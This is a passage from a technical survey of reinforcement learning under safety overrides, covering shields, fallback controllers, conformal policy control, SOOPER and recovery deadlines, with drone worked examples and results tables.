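| Almost open | −1,051 / 6.7% / 2% | −674 / 7.3% / 3% | −306 / 59.6% / 84% |
| Policy only | −1,096 / 0% / 0% | −703 / 0% / 0% | −341 / 0% / 77% |

An episode lasts 200 steps, so in the conservative setting the policy controlled about 1 step at the first stage, 16 at the second and 23 at the third. Those 23 steps were enough to improve the return from −373 to −215, which is better than either the policy or the fallback achieved alone. The acceptance rate stayed low largely because once the pendulum reaches the goal region, the fallback always controls it. A low acceptance rate after solo training therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy is poor.

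A low-return policy can also reduce the return when the fallback takes most of the steps. In an underwater vehicle task, the conservative setting gave the low-return policy only 11% of the steps, but the average return was −1,148, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. Across the four tasks and six settings, 15 of the 24 combinations with a low-return policy did significantly worse than the fallback, and only one did significantly better. With a high-return policy, 23 of the 24 did significantly better than the fallback, and nine of those also beat the policy on its own.

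Much depends on the critic, which learned to predict returns for the policy acting alone. The wrapper tolerated large errors in these predictions. In the conservative setting, adding random noise to them with a standard deviation of 20 times the required margin changed average returns only slightly, but at 200 times the margin, a treasure-collecting robot's return fell from 23 to −22.

Malaniya and colleagues kept the policy, critic and fallback fixed, so they did not test further training. If an on-policy algorithm continued training under the conservative rule on Pendulum, it would get about 23 accepted steps per episode from the best policy but only one from the worst. Here too, solo training would provide more data to learn from.

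### A planner trained on human driving

Demonstrations can provide a good starting policy without trial and error. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to plan a car's path by imitating 300 hours of human driving. A rule-based fallback layer then checked each planned path for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car could not make. If a path failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar path that passed.

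They compared the planner with and without the fallback layer in simulations based on recorded traffic.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner only | Planner with fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With the fallback layer, passive driving, in which the car was much slower than the human in the recording and had fallen behind, became 29.5% more common. In more than 150 miles of tests on public roads in San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The planner controlled the car for the remaining time, more than 90%, although it had never trained with the fallback layer.

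Vitelli and colleagues partly prepared the planner for unfamiliar states by shifting the car's position in the training data, so that the planner also practised from slightly off the human's path. As a side effect, the planner sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights. Vitelli and colleagues did not train the planner further with the fallback layer, so it is unclear how much of the passive driving it could have learned to avoid.

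With the fallback layer on, even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving had few collisions in simulation, although they drove erratically without it. Because the fallback could prevent most collisions, demonstrations were needed mainly to make the car drive well.

### Copying the fallback

If no human demonstrations exist, an engineer could first train the policy to copy the fallback. The acceptance rate would then start close to 1, because an override that accepts the fallback's actions should also accept the same actions from the policy. But this does not necessarily strengthen the learning signal.

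Suppose copying changes the policy in the one-decision example so that it proposes hovering with probability 0.97 and the turn, the detour and the dash with probability 0.01 each. The acceptance rate rises from 0.02 to 0.99, but the average return is still 5.04 and the push on the careful turn's logit is still +0.050. The policy now proposes hovering where the override previously made it hover, and it is no closer to finding the better action.

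Copying the fallback can help more when actions are continuous. If the fallback flies a drone along a street at 0.5 metres per second, a policy that copies it with small random variations will sometimes propose 0.6. The override allows this, the drone arrives sooner, and the policy learns to go faster. A policy that starts by proposing around 3 metres per second gets no such feedback if a filter corrects every proposal to 1. However, the fallback must make some progress on the task, because a drone that copies a hovering fallback may never earn the reward for a delivery.

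The closest evidence comes from methods that use the fallback's actions during training rather than before it. With SafeExplorer, the Ant robot did more than copy its fallback, because it imitated only successful recoveries and also learned from the reward.

Copying went badly wrong for Hamilton and colleagues' policies that learned from executed actions. With PPO, they almost never docked under any override. In the test shown in the table, the average correction was 12.8, although each thruster accepts commands only between −1 and 1, so the policies were proposing actions far outside the usable range. Without the override, these episodes ended after about 18 steps. The policies had not even learned to reproduce the backup controller. On the pendulum, SAC did as well with executed actions as with any other method, which fits the earlier point that executed actions are valid labels for off-policy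 learning.

A policy can also add little to the fallback even when no one set out to copy it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers under an override to choose both a command and the time until the next one. When the researchers fixed the timing on a pendulum task, the result degenerated into a standard linear controller, and the override acted on 80.6% of steps.

### When to continue training under the override

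A simple test after solo training is to switch the override on and measure the return and the acceptance rate in each part of the task. If both are high, further training will improve the policy little. This was roughly true of the Snake agents with neural networks, and of the figure-eight drone once its reward included a penalty. In these cases, the policy could learn the safety rule from its reward and observations, and the override seldom forced it to find a different strategy.

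Further training is more useful when the return drops sharply or the interventions cluster in one place. The drone that hovers at the crane has to learn another route, and a car that falls behind traffic has to learn to plan paths that the fallback layer will accept. Phan and colleagues successfully retrained an already competent rover on its overridden steps, which supports this approach. In *FAITH*, the filter is also learning, and a policy that does not adapt to it may make a good filter harder to learn, because the policy's unsafe proposals fill the filter's training data.

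The engineer may need the override from the beginning if solo training itself fails, as in *Guided by Guardrails*, or if the policy has to learn on real hardware. None of these studies compared solo training followed by training under the override with an equally long run under the override from the start. Hamilton and colleagues listed a similar comparison as future work.

Too much solo training can also make it harder for the policy to adapt to the override. Suppose the drone chooses the gap under the crane with probability 0.999 and the narrow street with probability 0.001. With the override on, the gap earns −200, because the drone hovers until its 200-step battery is empty, while the street earns 80. The push on the street's logit is only 0.28, and the drone tries the street about once in 1,000 flights. If the policy chose the street 10% of the time, the push would be 25, about 90 times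 as strong. An engineer who plans to continue training should therefore stop the solo phase while the policy still tries several routes, or penalise crashes heavily enough that the policy prefers the street from the start.

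## Can the override be loosened or tightened as the policy improves?

The remedies so far mostly keep the override rule fixed and change how the policy learns or where it starts. An engineer can also loosen the rule during training, as in SafeExplorer, or tighten it, as in *FAITH*.

Loosening the rule raises the acceptance rate p at once, even if the policy has learned nothing. The extra accepted steps give the policy more to learn from, but some of them may be dangerous. Changing the rule during training also changes the task, so results that assume a fixed override no longer apply directly.

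### Phasing the override in

Suppose the override lets through 10% of the proposals it would normally reject. In the one-decision example, the dash then earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5 on average, instead of 5. The policy's average return falls from 5.04 to −5.25, and the push towards the careful turn roughly triples, from +0.050 to +0.153. But the drone crashes on 9.8% of its flights, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

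Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, phase in an override for robots that navigate indoors by camera. In the first stage, which takes place in simulation, they don't restrict crashes. They train a performance policy together with a backup policy, and a safety critic decides which of them acts. The critic's value for a proposal is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ max{ g(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

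Here g(s) measures danger and is zero or higher in a collision. The maximum makes the critic estimate the danger at the worst moment ahead, and the minimum makes that estimate apply to the case where the robot takes the safest actions after this one. The backup policy acts when Q exceeds a threshold.

The schedule gradually raises γ from 0.8 towards 1. Suppose g is −1 before a collision and +1 at the collision, the threshold is 0, and a proposal makes a collision unavoidable k steps later. The formula then gives Q = −1 + 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.8, the override rejects the proposal only if the collision is at most 3 steps away, but at γ = 0.99 it does so up to 68 steps ahead. Early in training, the policy can therefore try moves that the override would reject once γ is close to 1.

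In the second stage, called Lab, the robot practises in more realistic conditions with the override in place. Hsu and colleagues report significantly fewer violations there than with critics that learn only from a yes-or-no record of failures, such as the one in Recovery RL. But the Lab environments in this study were also simulated.

The Lab stage ends with a guarantee for unseen rooms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward there is no lower than the average over N Lab environments minus

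√( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

where KL measures how far Lab training has moved the distribution of policies from the one learned in simulation. A run with a collision counts as zero reward. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the deduction is 0.07 if nothing has moved and 0.12 if KL is 20. The robot may change its behaviour a great deal, but each change weakens what the engineer can promise about it. The guaranteed levels of performance and safety were between 70% and 90%, so even the best of them allows failure in one new room out of ten.

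### Shields that relax as they learn the risks

Hsu and colleagues' override gets stricter, whereas a shield that has to learn its model of the environment usually gets looser. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its algorithm counts the transitions it observes, turns the counts into a range for each transition's probability, and builds a new shield from those ranges every 1,000 episodes.

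If the estimated risk of an action ranges from 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a *robust* shield blocks the action and an *optimistic* shield permits it. By default, the shield is robust and permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, the shield permits actions within one percentage point of the safest one.

A robust shield can get stuck in much the same way as a policy. When it has too little data on an action, it blocks the action and so collects no more data on it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which one of the estimators uses, the shield needs about 1,060 trials of an action without a failure to establish with 99% confidence that the action's risk is below 5%.

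Brorholt and colleagues therefore let exploration bypass the shield. On 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. With four actions, each blocked action is tried on 1.25% of visits to its state, so trying it 1,060 times takes about 85,000 visits. This may be why the estimator with statistical guarantees sometimes failed to become precise enough. The default estimator needs less data but gives no such guarantees.

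Safety does not hold throughout training, because random steps are not confined to permitted actions and a 100-step episode has only a 0.6% chance of containing none. Even so, in most of the five test environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. Confining random steps to permitted actions caused the agent to miss better routes in two environments and made no significant difference to the reward in some others.

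The hardest environment for the adaptive shield was Gravity, in which the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The table gives averages over 100 runs for the finished policy.

| Shield in Gravity | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Adaptive, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
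| Adaptive, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Adaptive, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, updated every 1,000 episodes, looks 6 steps ahead | 24.61 | 47.1% |

At the default setting, the agent was about as safe as with the true probabilities but earned less than half the reward, so the shield had not relaxed enough. Updating the shield less often helped here, probably because the first shield has no data. Every action then looks unsafe, and the rule for that case can permit many of them, so the agent explores more freely until the first update. In another environment, Sinkholes, frequent updates gave higher rewards, so no single update interval is best for every environment.

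Shortening the shield's horizon also loosens it, but sacrifices much more safety. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one with a higher reward but a small risk at each of 100 steps. Shields that looked ahead 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield looked ahead at least 100 steps.

An override can adjust its safety margin at every step. In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the controller may take an action only if the action's predicted safety value is at least as large as a margin for prediction error. The margin depends on how often and how severely the system has violated its constraints. If the predictions prove reliable, the margin can shrink, which allows the controller a wider range of actions. But because the margin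 is adjusted in response to violations, this method can't guarantee that none will occur.

### A limit on departure from a safe policy

An engineer may have no model of the environment at all, only a policy with an acceptable record. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the record of such a policy, π₀, to decide how far a newly trained policy, π, may depart from it. The combined policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

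min( π(a), β π₀(a) )

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new one. The user sets a risk tolerance, α, rather than β itself, and the method finds the largest β that the data support.

Suppose the drone picks one of three routes, and flying under the crane now counts as a violation.

| Route | Safe policy | New policy | Combined, β = 2.5 | Combined, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
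| Ring road | 90% | 5% | 22% | 20% |
| Narrow street | 9% | 15% | 67% | 60% |
| Gap under the crane | 1% | 80% | 11% | 20% |

At α = 0.2, the correct β is 5, but the method has to estimate it from past flights. It weights each flight by how much more or less often the combined policy would choose that route than the safe policy would. Suppose the safe policy has made 100 flights, one of which passed under the crane. At β = 5, that flight has a weight of 20 and all 100 flights have a total weight of 100. The method also assumes that the next flight will be a violation with the largest possible weight, again 20. The estimated risk is then (20 + 20)/(100 + 20), or 33%, which exceeds α. The largest β that keeps the estimate within α is 2.5. With 10,000 flights in the same proportions, the extra 20 has little effect, and β can rise almost to 5.

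A tolerance of 0.2 means that up to one action in five may break the rule, averaged over situations and over the possible sets of past data. The chance of at least one violation across several actions can be much higher than 20%. If ten flights each have an independent 20% risk, it is 89%. The tolerance also doesn't limit the risk in any particular situation. The drone could follow the rule in calm weather and break it on every windy day, as long as only one day in five is windy.

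The proven limit is slightly looser than α. For losses between 0 and 1, it is

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one observation were replaced by another. At α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The proof assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the software approximates them.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of biomolecular design, in which a small language model proposes sequences, some of them infeasible. Without the limit, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With α above 0.6, the model found slightly better sequences than without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer tries. An override can therefore speed up a search by rejecting useless proposals, but a tolerance of 60% makes sense only where a violation does no more harm than wasting a test.

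In the route example, the combined policy accepts 22.5% of the new policy's proposals at β = 2.5 and 25% at β = 5. More data raises the acceptance rate only a little because the new policy favors the forbidden route. The acceptance rate would rise much further if the new policy learned to favor the street.

### SOOPER

SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, keeps risky practice in a learned simulator and uses real flights to improve that simulator. It needs a fallback that already meets the safety budget, d, a limit on the expected discounted sum of safety costs in an episode. Each round has four steps:

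1. The real system runs the policy under the override. At each step, the rule adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the fallback afterwards. If the total is below d, the policy acts. Otherwise, the fallback does.
2. The new data update a model of the environment. In practice, the model is a set of neural networks, and their disagreement measures uncertainty.
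3. The cautious cost estimate is recalculated, with an extra charge wherever the model is uncertain.
4. The policy trains on flights simulated with the model. A simulated flight ends where the override would call the fallback.

Suppose the budget allows 5 seconds close to buildings, without discounting, and the drone has used 2. The model predicts another 2.4 seconds if the drone turns into the narrow street and the fallback then takes over. Adding 1 second for uncertainty brings the total to 5.4, so the fallback acts. After more flights, the addition for uncertainty falls to 0.3 seconds and the total to 4.7, so the override accepts the same proposal. The acceptance rate rises even though the budget hasn't changed.

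When a simulated flight is interrupted, its final reward is the lowest return that the fallback would earn from that point under any model consistent with the data. If the returns under those models range from 30 to 50, the final reward is 30, so a route that stays within the budget and earns 45 is worth learning. In SAILR, the designer has to choose this final reward.

Training also adds a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This is safer than the random steps Brorholt and colleagues used to solve the same problem. Their shield estimates each transition separately, so the only way to learn about a blocked action is to try it. SOOPER assumes that similar states and actions have similar results, so flights past the mouth of the street also reduce the uncertainty about flying into it.

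#### What the regret bound promises

*Regret* is the return lost by not having used the best safe policy from the first episode. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, total regret over N real episodes grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

apart from constant factors. Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment, and it also grows with N. If it stayed constant, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would multiply the limit on total regret by 10 and divide the average per episode by 10. The large exponent matters, though. If Γ grew as fast as the seventh root of N, the limit would grow in proportion to N and promise no improvement.

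The regret bound applies to the combined return of the policy and the fallback, so it includes what the drone loses while the fallback flies. If learning stalled permanently, regret would grow in proportion to N, which the theorem rules out when Γ grows slowly enough. As the model improves, the override is less likely to interrupt a policy that is safe. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, but that SAILR gives no conditions that ensure they do.

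The theorem counts real episodes and assumes that each round finds the best policy for the current model. It doesn't limit how many simulated updates that takes, so the slow starts described earlier can still occur inside the simulator, where they use up computing time. The proof also requires smooth dynamics, random disturbances of a particular kind, and a model that estimates its own uncertainty correctly, which neural networks aren't guaranteed to do.

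In five tasks where the fallback had trained under slightly wrong dynamics, SOOPER kept within the budget throughout training and matched or beat every other method that did the same. It was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Averaged over five runs, it roughly doubled the fallback's reward while staying within the budget. The main results include rewards and costs but not acceptance rates, so they don't show how quickly the policy took over from the fallback.

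### Interventions that come too early

Some overrides interrupt a policy that was about to recover. Suppose a drone is 6 metres from a wall when a gust pushes it towards the wall at 4 metres per second, and the rule calls the fallback whenever the drone approaches a wall faster than 3 metres per second. The fallback takes over at once. A policy that braked at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped 2 metres from the wall, but it never trains on this recovery.

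A *recovery deadline* gives the policy time to correct the problem before the fallback steps in, but it has to leave the fallback enough room. Suppose the system is moving at 4 metres per second towards a wall 6 metres away, and the fallback can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The fallback needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so it could wait one second if the speed stayed the same. But an untrained policy may accelerate towards the wall. If it does so at 4 metres per second squared, the fallback has to start braking within 0.41 seconds.

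A fixed deadline must allow for this worst case, but 0.41 seconds is too short for the gentle braking policy, which is still flying at about 3.2 metres per second by then. Recalculating the deadline at every step lets the braking policy keep control until it stops, and the override still takes over from the accelerating policy just in time. At 50 steps per second, even the accelerating policy gets about 20 accepted steps where the old rule gave it none.

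The recalculated rule switches at the edge of the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that even this rule can override the learned controller when it would have been safe. For example, a learned controller that can swerve may be safe where a fallback that only brakes is not. The paper uses reinforcement learning to find a switching rule that leaves the learned controller in control more of the time. The best rule depends on what that controller would do next, so it would keep changing while the controller is still training.

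Premature interventions can be very common. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) tested monitors that switch a walking robot to a balancing policy when they predict a fall. One baseline triggered in more than 86% of harmless states. The paper's own monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes, and still reduced failures under stronger pushes. A policy training under the baseline would keep a low acceptance rate however well it walked.

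Waiting to intervene is also risky. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 66 failed runs of a robot policy and looked for any point from which the policy could have recovered by simply continuing. Only 14 runs had one, and in half of those the last such point came by step 44 of 220. Alarms often came after that point, so a deadline for intervening can't rely on them. Because the study covered only failed runs, it doesn't show how often waiting works. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) leaves the deployed controller unfiltered only while a certified recovery is still possible. It chooses when to switch based on how much recovery would improve on continuing and how abrupt the handover would be.

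The override must also return control to the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues list several conditions for releasing a latching override, including a fixed time, a particular system configuration and a human decision. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) proves that the number of switches is finite by tracking a measure of the remaining distance to the goal. Each completed recovery must reduce this measure by more than a rejected action can increase it. For example, if a recovery removes at least 1.5 units and a rejected action adds at most 0.5, each cycle reduces the measure by at least 1 unit, so a system that starts 10 units from the goal needs at most about ten recoveries. For some handovers, the paper also limits the number of steps before the learned policy regains control.

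### Acceptance and risk compared

| Approach | Does the acceptance rate rise? | What risk pays for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Phasing in a far-sighted critic | It starts high, and the rule then tightens | Crashes in simulation |
| Adaptive shield | Usually, but the shield may stay too strict | Random steps that ignore the shield |
| Limit on departure from a safe policy | With more data, up to a point set by α | An average share of violations close to α |
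| SOOPER | In theory, as the model improves | Safety costs up to the budget, and an inaccurate model |
| Recovery deadline | Immediately, in states the old rule overrode | The fallback takes over with less room to spare |

SOOPER and the recovery deadline are the most promising for training on real hardware, because neither requires executing actions that its own safety test rejects. Both depend heavily on the fallback. With weak fallbacks like those of Daneshmand and colleagues' walker, handing over later would probably make rescues even harder.

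With any of these methods, the acceptance rate may rise because the policy improved or because the rule was loosened. To find out which, an engineer can save the original rule and run each new version of the policy under it in a simulator. If the original rule also accepts more of the policy's actions, the policy has improved by that rule's standard. If it doesn't, the policy may still have learned something useful, such as how to recover from a gust, and the return without interventions is the better measure.
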